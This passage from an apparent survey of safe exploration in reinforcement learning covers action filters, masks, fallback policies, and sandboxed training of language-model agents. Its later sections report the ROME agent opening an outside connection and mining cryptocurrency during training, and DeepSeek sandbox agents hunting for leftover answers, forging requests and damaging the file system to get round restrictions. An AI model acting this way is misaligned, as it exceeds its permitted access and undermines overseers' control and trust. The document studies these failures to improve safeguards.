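With w = 1 and a safe limit of 0.5, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.8 and 0.25 for a proposal of 1. The critic's estimates then rise as proposals move back towards 0.5. A fixed penalty lowers the estimated value of unsafe proposals relative to safe ones, but it is the same at 0.8 and 1, so the flat region remains. It can still help an agent that samples widely enough to try proposals on both sides of the limit, which may be why a fixed penalty was sufficient for Krasowski and colleagues. In the Cart-Pole tests, no run stalled once the researchers added a distance penalty and trained the critic on proposed actions.

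When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot fix the zero gradient, because the filter's derivative causes it. Markgraf and colleagues tried two other remedies. One adds the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss, which pulls unsafe proposals back to the limit but no further. The other trains a second critic to predict future corrections, so the policy can learn to avoid states where corrections are frequent.

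Both remedies improved TD3 on all four tasks. On each task, at least one of them matched or beat a filter in the environment with a penalty. That comparison slightly favours the filter in the policy, because it counts the better of two remedies on each task and the researchers used the best of four penalty weights for every method. A designer who can make only one or two attempts may still prefer the simpler design, which puts the filter in the environment and adds a distance penalty.

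Penalties can reduce performance when the best route runs close to the hazard. They slightly reduced A2C's performance in the obstacle task but improved it considerably on the pendulum and drone tasks, where the goal lies in the middle of the safe region and the agent can stay far from the limit without losing reward.

### Masks for continuous actions

A mask can avoid aliasing if it maps each proposed action to a different safe action. Krasowski and colleagues did this by shrinking the agent's range of actions to a smaller box with the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions if the safe set has a different shape. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended the idea to other convex sets using three kinds of mask.

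The *ray mask* pulls each proposal towards the centre of the safe set. If c is that centre, the executed action is

$$a_{\text{safe}} = c + \frac{\text{distance from } c \text{ to the edge of the safe set}}{\text{distance from } c \text{ to the edge of the full range}}\,(a - c)$$

with both distances measured in the direction of the proposal. For speeds from −1 to 1 with a safe limit of 0.5, the centre is −0.25. A proposal of 0.8 becomes −0.25 + (0.75 / 1.25) × 1.05 = 0.38, and a proposal of 1 becomes 0.5. Different proposals stay different, so the critic can still rank them. The usual policy gradient formula also remains valid, because the rescaling does not depend on the policy's parameters.

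With the *generator mask*, the agent chooses coordinates that describe only points in the safe set. The set must be built from a fixed number of directions, and when there are more directions than controls, different coordinates can describe the same action. The *distributional mask* removes the unsafe part of the policy's probability distribution and rescales the rest, as masking does for discrete actions. Sampling from that distribution is slow because the method takes N³ random steps before it accepts an action with N controls, or 64 steps for a drone with four. The method also approximates the gradient because the exact one is too difficult to compute.

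Stolz and colleagues tested the three masks on four tasks, and PPO learned faster and reached higher final rewards with any of the masks than without one. In three of the tasks, the permitted actions were the safe ones. In the fourth, a simulated walker, they were the actions that a limited power supply could support, so that result concerns efficiency rather than harm. The masks need a convex safe set with a known centre and edge. If an obstacle leaves two separate safe ranges, such as sharp left and sharp right turns, the designer has to choose one or use another method.

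### Restricting only movement towards the hazard

A filter can also slow learning by correcting actions that were already safe. ATACOM, a filter for robots, scales down the part of an action that moves toward a nearby limit and leaves movement along the limit unchanged. The original version also scales down movement away from the limit. If it reduces movement toward a wall to a tenth of normal speed, a robot arm backing away from the wall also moves at a tenth of normal speed, so it stays near the hazard for longer.

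*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the filter to restrict only movement towards the limit. At each step, the filter calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit and ignores any limit the robot is moving away from. The change doesn't weaken the original safety guarantee, which assumes a perfect model of the robot and its limits.

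Magliano and colleagues tested this on two simulated robot arms playing air hockey and on a drone following a moving target around an obstacle, with 15 runs per method. With the new filter, learning was faster on every task and final performance was generally better. Violations were close to zero with both filters. The new filter, which is less restrictive, allowed slightly more of them only in the first stage of training.

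That exception matters if even one violation is unacceptable. In the more realistic air hockey task, the agent also learned to move faster, which may have caused small violations because the filter's model left out the motor controller. A wider safety margin would help, and widening it reduced the directional filter's performance only slightly.

In one version of the method, the filter must learn the limits from data. Skipping the initial period of unrestricted data collection made training safer, because the agent spent less time acting without a working filter. The designer should include violations from any such period in the total.

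### Taking the filter away

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that an agent trained with a filter may be unsafe without it, so the filter has to stay on after training. This is a problem if the filter is a person, needs sensors that the final product lacks, or takes too long to compute.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tries to train a policy to act safely without the filter. Its critic never has to evaluate actions that the filter would have changed. The policy learns to imitate the actions the filter allowed, with more weight on those that turned out well and on steps where the filter intervened. Because every example is safe, a policy that fitted unlimited data perfectly would satisfy all the constraints that the agent can sense. A real network is trained on limited data, so it can still choose an unsafe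 action in situations that were rare in that data.

The designer can measure how much the policy depends on the filter by logging how often the filter intervenes and how large its corrections are. If the intervention rate is still 40 per cent late in training, the policy still relies heavily on the filter. A rate near zero is encouraging, but it reflects only the states that the agent visits with the filter on. If a simulator is available, the designer can also test the policy in it with the filter off, including from starting points close to the hazard.

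## Exploring outward from a policy known to be safe

A shield can prevent the first accident because its designer has already described the hazard and how the environment behaves. Many designers have no such model, but they have something weaker, such as a slow controller that has never hit anything or a patch of ground they have checked. An agent can start there, use its observations to work out what else is safe, and gradually do more.

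An agent needs some prior knowledge of this kind if its first step has to be safe. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, identify two requirements. The agent must know of at least one safe state or action, or it cannot make a first move. It must also be able to infer something about the safety of a state from the safety of similar states, or it can never leave the ones it started with.

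### Being able to get back

One way to judge whether an action is safe is to check whether the agent can undo it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares an agent that does this to a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift. Most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, meaning the agent can reach any state from any other. This assumption fails for most physical machines. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot reach any other state.

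Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that someone may recall the agent at any moment, with probability 1 − γ at each step. Let s₀ be the home state and s_T the state in which the recall finds the agent. An exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy for which

$$\Pr\big(\text{the return policy leads from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0\big) \ge p$$

This probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

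The definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states is not enough. If a bridge has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing, an agent that crosses twice gets home with probability 0.90, but one that crosses ten times gets home with probability 0.60. The return policy must also be the same for every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose one of two doors leads home and the other opens onto a pit. An agent that cannot tell the doors apart has only an even chance of getting home, even though a way home certainly exists.

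Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with a maze whose passages are open or closed depending on unknown true-or-false variables. A way home is possible only if some combination of values satisfies a given logical formula, and checking whether one does is a classic hard problem.

Their approximation replaces all the possible environments with a single average one and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If P(s′|s, a) is the unknown probability of moving to state s′ and P̄(s′|s, a) is its average, the correction for an action is

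$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

The algorithm first computes the best return policy from every state, along with a lower bound on its chance of success. It then looks for the policy that explores most while keeping that bound above p at the time of recall. Both steps are standard planning problems, and the agent repeats them after every move.

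For example, suppose the only way home is up a ledge that the agent has not seen clearly, and there is a 0.8 chance that the ledge is low enough to climb. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The chance v of getting home then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v, so v = 1. This is wrong because retrying does not help if the ledge is too high. The correction is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt, which changes the equation to v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32 and gives v = 0.6. The true value is 0.8, so the method overestimates the risk by a factor of two.

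Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a model of Mars, using height data for an area of two square kilometres. The simulated rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much each version reduced the uncertainty of the map in 15,000 steps, and how long it took to plan each step.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in map uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
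|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A version that required a 0.98 chance of return but left out the correction did equally badly. These results come from one stretch of terrain, where the main hazard was getting stuck, so caution helped the rover explore. If the hazard is a shortcut that occasionally breaks a wheel, caution may well slow exploration.

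The ability to return is only part of safety, because a robot that knocks over a vase and then drives home still meets that requirement. To address such harm, the designer can add a second constraint, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a set of approved states and actions.

### Growing a region of safe states

If safety varies smoothly from place to place, the agent can judge a state before entering it. Wachi and Sui give each state s a safety value g(s), which must stay at or above a threshold h. The agent does not know these values in advance, but it can take noisy measurements of them in the states it visits. For a rover, g might measure how level the ground is.

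Their method, SNO-MDP, estimates g with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited points from measurements nearby. Each prediction comes with a confidence interval, which is narrow close to the measurements and wide far away. Let l(s′) be the lower end of the interval at a state s′ in the safe region, and let L be the fastest rate at which g can change with distance. The agent can then certify another state s if

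$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

where d(s, s′) is the distance between the two states. With h = 0, L = 0.1 per cell and a lower bound of 0.25, the agent can certify cells up to two cells away. If more measurements raise the lower bound to 0.35, it can certify cells three cells away.

A certified state joins the safe region only if the agent can reach it from the region and get back through certified states. This excludes a flat shelf at the bottom of a cliff. The method also uses the upper ends of the intervals to keep a larger, optimistic set of states that might be safe. The agent is not yet allowed to enter the extra states, but they show where further measurements could enlarge the safe region. Once SNO-MDP has explored enough, it looks for the policy with the highest reward inside the safe region.

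Fitting a Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row for each observation, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. These methods also keep a list of every state. A robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million states, not counting its speed.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) addresses the first of these problems by replacing the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of each state. The algorithm stores only a few running totals per state, so the time needed to process a new measurement doesn't grow with the number of earlier ones. On simulated Martian terrain, the method explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation.

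The simpler average is less precise. Its error bound contains a term Lλ that doesn't shrink with more measurements, because neighbouring states may have different values. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a 20-by-20 grid, the bound is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never fall below 0.08. The agent therefore needs more steps to expand its region, so saving computation this way is a poor choice if each step wears out a machine and computing time is plentiful. The method also still needs a list of states, a known L and a perfect model of where each action leads.

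### Where the region stops growing

Yang and colleagues asked how large a feasible zone an agent can reach without taking any risk. A larger zone gives the agent more data, which makes its model more accurate, and a more accurate model allows a larger zone. The process ends at what they call an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model permits and the model is as accurate as data from the zone can make it.

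They prove that the zone can grow past its first limit only if the agent can learn something about actions outside it from data collected inside it. Their method assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose the agent knows that a push of 1 moves a cart to position 5, and that outcomes differ by at most 1.5 times the difference in the push. A push of 1.2 must then move the cart to a position between 4.7 and 5.3. If every position in that range is safe, and the agent can stay safe after reaching any of them, it can try the stronger push.

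Yang and colleagues tested the method on small control problems, and no violations occurred. In one problem, the agent controlled the position and speed of an object on a line, and the zone grew to its maximum size in eight rounds. In another, the agent controlled a pendulum, and the zone stopped growing at 52 per cent of its maximum size. The equilibrium may be that small, or the algorithm may have stopped short of it. Finding the most accurate model is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses an approximation that can leave some uncertainty.

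The results also depend heavily on the agent's prior knowledge. In the first problem, the true limit on how fast outcomes can change was 1.73. The agent still found the whole zone when it assumed a limit of 1.90, but found only about 1 per cent of it when it assumed 2.00. Shrinking the set of states and actions it understood perfectly at the start had a similar effect, reducing the share it found to 0.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate of the limit and gradually lowering it. But an estimate below the true value removes the safety guarantee, and an agent that has stopped exploring has little new data for choosing a better estimate.

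### SOOPER: a safe policy instead of a list of safe states

Listing the safe states is impractical for robots with continuous movements or camera images, but a designer may still have a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that uses such a policy as a fallback. A second policy learns the task, and the fallback takes over when the task policy's next action could put the cost budget at risk.

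SOOPER keeps a set of *plausible models*, all the descriptions of the environment that are consistent with its data so far. In episode n, a learned model predicts the next state as μ_n(s, a), with an uncertainty of σ_n(s, a). A model f is plausible if it satisfies

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for every state and action, in this episode and all earlier ones. For example, if the prediction is that a car will be 2.0 metres ahead, with an uncertainty of 0.1 and β = 2, plausible models put it between 1.8 and 2.2 metres ahead. The first set comes from a simulator with a known error bound or from existing data. Later sets are smaller because each episode rules out some models.

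Ideally, the algorithm would calculate the cost of an action under the worst plausible model, but searching through all of them is intractable. SOOPER instead uses the average prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

The first action in this sum is a, and the fallback policy chooses all the others. Wendl and colleagues prove that, for a large enough λ, the result is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model.

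At step t, the agent carries out the proposed action only if

$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where d is the budget. Otherwise the fallback acts. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already spent 6, and discounting is negligible. An action with an estimated future cost of 3 brings the total to 9, so the agent takes it. An action with an estimated future cost of 5 would bring the total to 11, so the fallback takes over. Discounting relaxes the rule later in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a future cost of 5 counts as only 3.0 at step 50, and the agent would take that action too.

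The fallback can still meet the budget when it takes over because the previous action passed the same test, which included the expected cost of switching to the fallback right afterwards. SOOPER therefore applies the idea of a safe return to costs, with a policy in place of a home state. It relies on everything the fallback would do after taking over, whereas filters that correct single actions change one move at a time.

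The rule also allows more actions as the agent learns. An estimate of 5 might consist of 2 for expected harm and 3 for uncertainty. If more data reduce the uncertainty part to 1, the estimate falls to 3 and the agent can take an action it previously had to avoid.

### Training in simulated episodes that end at the handover

The task policy trains mostly in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. The simulated episode ends whenever the switching rule would call the fallback, and the task policy then receives a final reward equal to a conservative estimate of the fallback's return from that state.

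Suppose the fallback would earn 4 by driving slowly around obstacles. If the task policy can earn 7 by steering closer to them without triggering the rule, it learns to do so. If it can earn only 3, it learns to hand over to the fallback. Early-terminated MDPs also turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one by ending episodes, but the designer has to choose the final reward by hand. According to Wendl and colleagues, SAILR, an earlier algorithm by Wagener and colleagues that also ends episodes at the handover, has the same drawback.

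SOOPER adds a reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without this reward, the agent might settle for the best policy it can currently prove safe and never collect the data that would permit a better one. ActSafe, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, first explores without any task reward and then learns the task, so it may do the task badly while it explores. SOOPER learns about safety and the task at the same time.

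### What the proof covers

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the budget, including the first episode. They also bound the *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. It grows at most in proportion to

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment from that amount of data. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero if Γ grows slowly enough, roughly more slowly than the seventh root of N. By comparison, Wendl and colleagues point out that SAILR's guarantee covers only the final policy and requires the handovers to become rare, without stating when this will happen. MASE needs an emergency stop that works in every state.

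The proof requires random disturbances with a known form, known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and a known bound on how complicated the dynamics are. The learned uncertainty must be large enough to include the true dynamics. The fallback policy must meet the budget in every environment that was plausible at the start.

The guarantee concerns expected cost, so a catastrophe is still possible, as it is with any budget above zero. Wendl and colleagues list limits on the probability of entering particular states as future work.

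The uncertainty penalty in the proof is also very large. Its weight λ includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. If the remaining factors equal 1, an uncertainty of only 0.01 at each step adds 99 to the discounted cost. With a budget of 10, the fallback would never hand over control. The working version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which may all be wrong in the same way. The evidence for its safety therefore comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

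### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in altered versions of five simulated tasks, then continued training in the correct versions, with five runs per method. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, the constrained algorithm CRPO and a Lagrangian method, all starting from the same fallback. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task. On each task, its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget.

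SOOPER also stayed within its budget when it learned to swing up a pole from camera images, and when its fallback came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task. In the simulated tests, each cost was normally an average over 128 episodes, so individual episodes could exceed the budget even when the reported cost was within it.

The hardware test of SOOPER used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller chose an action 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five training runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and kept the measured cost within the budget.

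The race car is better evidence than the simulations because nobody had programmed the difference between the simulator and the real world. But it is one small car on one course, and its designers already had a detailed physical model. A household robot would face many more situations that were missing from its simulator.

### Choosing when the safety policy takes over

SOOPER estimates what would happen if the fallback took over after the next action. Recovery RL, an earlier method with separate task and recovery policies, estimates what would happen if the task policy continued. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) argues that Recovery RL's approach makes the agent too cautious. It compares the agent to a learner driver who keeps veering off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. If an instructor can always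 steer the car back, the learner can keep practising on them.

The method, DEA-RRL, therefore estimates the risk under the recovery policy. It is meant to block only *dead ends*, states from which no policy can avoid failure. Suppose failure always follows within five steps of entering a dead end, and the discount factor for cost is 0.9. An action that leads into a dead end then has an estimated cost of at least 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If the recovery policy is perfect and nothing is random, every other action has a cost of zero, so a threshold of 0.59 separates the two kinds of action exactly.

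With a real recovery policy, the line is less clear. Zhang and colleagues train theirs on recordings of both safe and unsafe episodes, so accidents must already have happened, either in reality or in simulation. If the estimate for the recovery policy is too optimistic, DEA-RRL will let the agent go farther into danger than Recovery RL would. DEA-RRL's advantage depends on the recovery policy being much better than the untrained task policy.

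Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, tested a safety policy on two unstable systems, a drone and a cart balancing a pole. Doing nothing leads to failure in both, so an emergency stop would not help. They first trained the safety policy in simulation from many starting positions. A second policy then learned to reach goals, and the safety policy took over when the risk was too high.

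Risk was measured as the number of steps the safety policy would need to reach a stable position, averaged over the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes. If the predicted distance from failure was too small, the risk was set to its maximum. For the cart, the safety policy took over when the risk rose above 70 steps and gave back control when it fell below 30. The gap between the thresholds gives the system time to settle before the task policy resumes control. For the drone, equal thresholds were safer, so a designer has to tune the thresholds for each machine.

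Training with this method led to far fewer failures than ordinary training. The worst cart run had 27 failures in 500,000 steps and the worst drone run had 7 in a million, while some runs had none. The cart's success rate was about 70 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for an agent trained without protection, partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the edge. Lowering the cart's takeover threshold from 70 steps to 30 eliminated failures in every run, but the agent then reached very few goals.

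A safety policy can also guide exploration before there is any danger. In SaGui, short for "safe guide", an agent starts with a policy that explores safely without a particular task, and uses it to learn a new one. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, train such a policy by maximizing the entropy of the states it visits while limiting the expected total cost. Entropy is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over all the states it can reach. In their tests, starting from this policy improved safety and learning speed on later tasks.

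A guide is most useful when rewards are rare, because a fallback that only stays safe collects little new information. But the guide has to be trained first. CEM enforces its cost limit with a Lagrangian multiplier, which can let the cost exceed the limit during that training, so the early stages should run in a simulator.

If no safety policy exists, an agent can build one from actions that previously returned it to safety. In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) store every action that took the agent from a dangerous state to a safe one. When the agent gets into similar danger, it reuses the stored action with the highest reward. Adding this memory to a Lagrangian method cut failures during training by more than half in three of six robot tasks, but made no difference in a task where a robot hand turned a pen. The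 memory initially holds only what the agent collects in a short period of pretraining, so the method reduces accidents but does not protect the first steps.

### When the fallback itself is unsafe

All of the stronger guarantees assume, without proof, that the fallback is safe. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found direct evidence that this assumption matters. In their main cart experiment, every failure happened while the safety policy was in control. Of four safety policies trained in the same way with different random seeds, one had no failures in three runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. In the failure they show as typical, the critics' estimates differed sharply just before the pole fell, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in that situation.

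SOOPER has a related weakness if its fallback policy and its first set of plausible models come from the same simulator. If the simulator leaves out a patch of ice, for example, the fallback may skid on it, and the cost estimate will not predict the skid. The switching rule then gives control to a policy that is unsafe because of the same omission that made the estimate wrong.

One reply is that the assumption is often reasonable. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a known policy that uses less than its full budget as a standard requirement for learning without violations. For a self-driving car, they suggest a rule-based controller that drives slowly and prioritizes avoiding collisions. This controller doesn't have to be good at the task, so it can be much simpler than the policy the agent eventually learns.

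If the fallback is safe but its exact cost is unknown, Li and colleagues' algorithm can estimate the cost conservatively and still avoid all violations with high probability. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm first has to find one, but its total violation stays below a constant however long training continues. LSVI-AE's total violation keeps growing with the square root of the number of episodes. However, Li and colleagues study a more favourable setting, with a finite number of states, limits on expected cost, and at least one policy that meets those limits by a margin. Their agent's violations also happen at the start of training, so the method doesn't help if the first violation is a catastrophe.

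A designer can also test a fixed fallback before training begins, which is impossible for a task policy that doesn't exist yet. If the fallback completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The trials must include the situations in which it will have to take over, because a fallback that drives a car perfectly from a standing start may fail if it takes over at full speed, halfway through a turn.

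The designer can collect such situations by running an untrained task policy in a simulator and saving the states in which the switching rule calls the fallback. The designer should repeat this as the task policy improves, because a faster policy will hand over control to the fallback in harder states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest two further safeguards that they have not yet tested. The switching rule could account for disagreement between the critics, and the safety policy could continue to learn during exploration. Further learning would change the safety policy that the designer has tested, so the designer would have to repeat the trials for each new version.

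## Training language-model agents that act through tools

A language-model agent acts by writing text that another program carries out, such as a shell command, a database query or a request to send an email. Unlike a robot's motors and their limits, these actions cannot be listed in advance, and their effects can reach far beyond the training machine.

### Commands as actions

The model writes a command one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If a command a consists of the tokens w₁ to w_n, its probability is

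$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(w_k \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

where the state s contains the task, the earlier commands and their results. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁰³ possible commands of 20 tokens, so a filter cannot check them all before the agent chooses. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent called ROME, treats everything the model writes between one result and the next as a single action. It usually consists of some reasoning followed by a tool call.

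A language-model agent explores by sampling from its own probabilities. This resembles softmax exploration, except that the agent starts with strong preferences learned from human text. Epsilon-greedy exploration would be useless because random tokens almost never form a valid command. The training program runs the same task several times, compares the scores, and makes the better attempts more probable. Unlike an untrained agent on the lava grid, a language model rarely does something destructive by accident, but it may well delete files when a disk is full, because people often do so in that situation.

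Even a rare harmful action can occur many times during large-scale training. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes, or isolated test computers, for 122 training runs of coding agents in two weeks. If each sandbox hosted one episode, a harmful action that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would have occurred about 310 times.

Agents can also stop exploring during training. In *RAGEN* (2025), agents trained on multi-turn tasks often improved early and then collapsed into fixed patterns of reasoning. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that entropy per token typically falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, usually between steps 20 and 50, and all attempts at a task become identical.

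Verma blames a common rule that stops an update from pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20 per cent. Under this rule, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the limit to 28 per cent for increases lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. Verma also advises intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. Low entropy matters for safety because an agent that always makes the same attempt can't learn to drop a harmful habit, since it never produces a better alternative to learn from.

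### Hazards defined by their consequences

Since a designer cannot list the dangerous commands, they can label the tools instead. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels. Pure tools only calculate, read tools look up information, and write tools make changes that the agent can correct later. Destructive tools delete data, reach other people or move money. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may have read it before anyone notices a mistake.

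Each label comes with a rule. The agent must read a record before changing it, and it must propose a destructive action and wait for the user's approval before taking it. A program can check these rules by replaying the agent's calls, without a human or another model. In the main test set, the untrained model deleted or sent something without approval 94 times.

Kovalenko and Redchych then trained small models on correct examples. The models learned to ask for approval before using familiar tools, but this behavior depended on the tools' names, and much of it disappeared in an online shop with new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. The scheme also suits narrow tools better than general ones. A tool that deletes calendar events always has the same effect, but a shell can list a folder or erase it, depending on the command.

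### The ROME incident

ROME is an open-source agent for software tasks, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The paper describing it appeared on 31 December 2025. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

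The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times and in several runs. The team compared the alert times with the training records and found that the unusual traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself. It had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

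*Let It Flow* reports that these actions were neither requested in the prompts nor required by the tasks. The team called them "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning and concluded that current models are markedly underdeveloped in safety, security and controllability. It sorted the problems in its logs into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of human-set limits, and behaviour that people cannot trust or audit. To train against these problems, the team planted hazards in the prompts, files or tools of ordinary tasks and produced example solutions that avoided them. In a code-editing task, for instance, changing a protected system file might look like a shortcut.

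The evidence that the agent acted on its own is fairly strong, because the firewall data match the training logs, but the evidence that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour is weaker. The account of the incident doesn't include a count of the affected episodes or a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, which might have done the same things if sampled as many times. It also leaves out whether the new training data stopped the behaviour.

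News reports added claims to the paper's account. Live Science, in *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, described mining as a way for the agent to reach a high score and suggested that ROME's training data might have included material on mining. Both are inferences. The paper's account of the incident does not link mining to reward, and ROME's training tasks were scored by tests of the finished work, which mining would not help it pass. Axios reported in March 2026, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, that the team had added tighter restrictions, and Live Science reported the same. The paper's account of the team's response mentions only the analysis and the new data. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios' request for comment.

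The team learned of the problem from a firewall that was independent of the training program. The reward curves showed no sign of the problem. The team could trace the cause only because it had logged every tool call.

### Sandboxes and the route to a live system

The usual precaution is to train the agent on copies of the services it will later use, such as a mock shop that can accept ten thousand orders without charging anyone. Verma makes this precaution a fixed rule for an agent that operates websites. The agent takes no irreversible actions during training, and its access widens one stage at a time.

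| Stage | What the agent may use | Irreversible actions | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded examples | Logs | No | No |
| Learning from better and worse examples | Logs | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Sandbox with mock services | No | No |
| Final testing | Dry-run mode | No | Possibly |
| Live use | Live system | Only within limits on scope and rate | For risky actions |

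The agent must pass a check before it moves on from each training stage. After imitation, it must write tool calls that the software can read. After learning from pairs of examples, it must break fewer safety rules than before. During reinforcement learning, its success in the sandbox must rise without a collapse in entropy, and before release it must complete a real request from start to finish. Verma puts the safety examples before reinforcement learning because an agent under strong pressure to finish tasks may otherwise break a safety rule to complete a few more. This advice comes from practice, and Verma does not compare agents trained with and without these stages.

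Sandboxes can fail too. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system that DeepSeek has used for all sandboxed training and evaluation from its V3.2 model to V4.1. Some agents searched the sandbox's files for leftover answers, tried to forge user requests, or looked for finished solutions on the network. After engineers restricted file access, one agent trying to get around the restriction damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

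Other failures were plain mistakes. One agent searched every file on its machine and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system. Another was supposed to attack a separate test machine but ran the commands on its own machine. A third ran a command whose endless output filled tens of gigabytes of storage. Agents can cause damage without having a harmful goal, so a sandbox has to contain mistakes as well as deliberate misbehavior.

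DeepSeek's engineers now restrict which files and internal channels an agent can use, even when it has administrator rights inside the sandbox. Each task also has a list of network services the agent may contact, and the system rejects all other traffic. These controls work like the action filters used in robotics, but they check the resources a command tries to access instead of its wording, so they don't require a list of 10¹⁰³ commands. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* states that the controls offer no general protection against destructive actions, such as those that trigger bugs in the operating system.

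A sandbox also removes the consequences that the agent could learn from. If a mock payment costs nothing and the reward depends only on finishing the task, the agent has no reason to spend carefully. The designer therefore needs to record each mock deletion, payment and message as a cost.

### Learning rules from one-bit warnings

Listing every hazard in advance is hard, but a person or a monitoring program can often tell when something has gone wrong. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested whether a language model can work out the safety rules solely from warnings that an action was dangerous. In its method, EPO-Safe, the model plans its actions using a short list of written rules, and its weights stay unchanged. After each step, the model receives a bit that is 1 if the action was dangerous and 0 otherwise. After a few episodes, it reviews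 what happened and rewrites the rules.

If σ stands for the rules and d_t for the warning at step t, the aim is

$$\max_{\sigma}\ J_r(\pi_\sigma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t\Big] = 0$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process with a budget of zero, except that the method searches over written rules instead of network weights. The model's reasoning replaces an optimization algorithm, so nothing guarantees that the rules will meet the constraint.

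Gallego tested the agents on five grids from Leike and colleagues, with three rounds of three episodes and three runs for each method. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's median final score on a hidden measure that includes safety. The agents in the middle column reviewed their rewards but received no warnings, and those in the last column kept the same instructions throughout.

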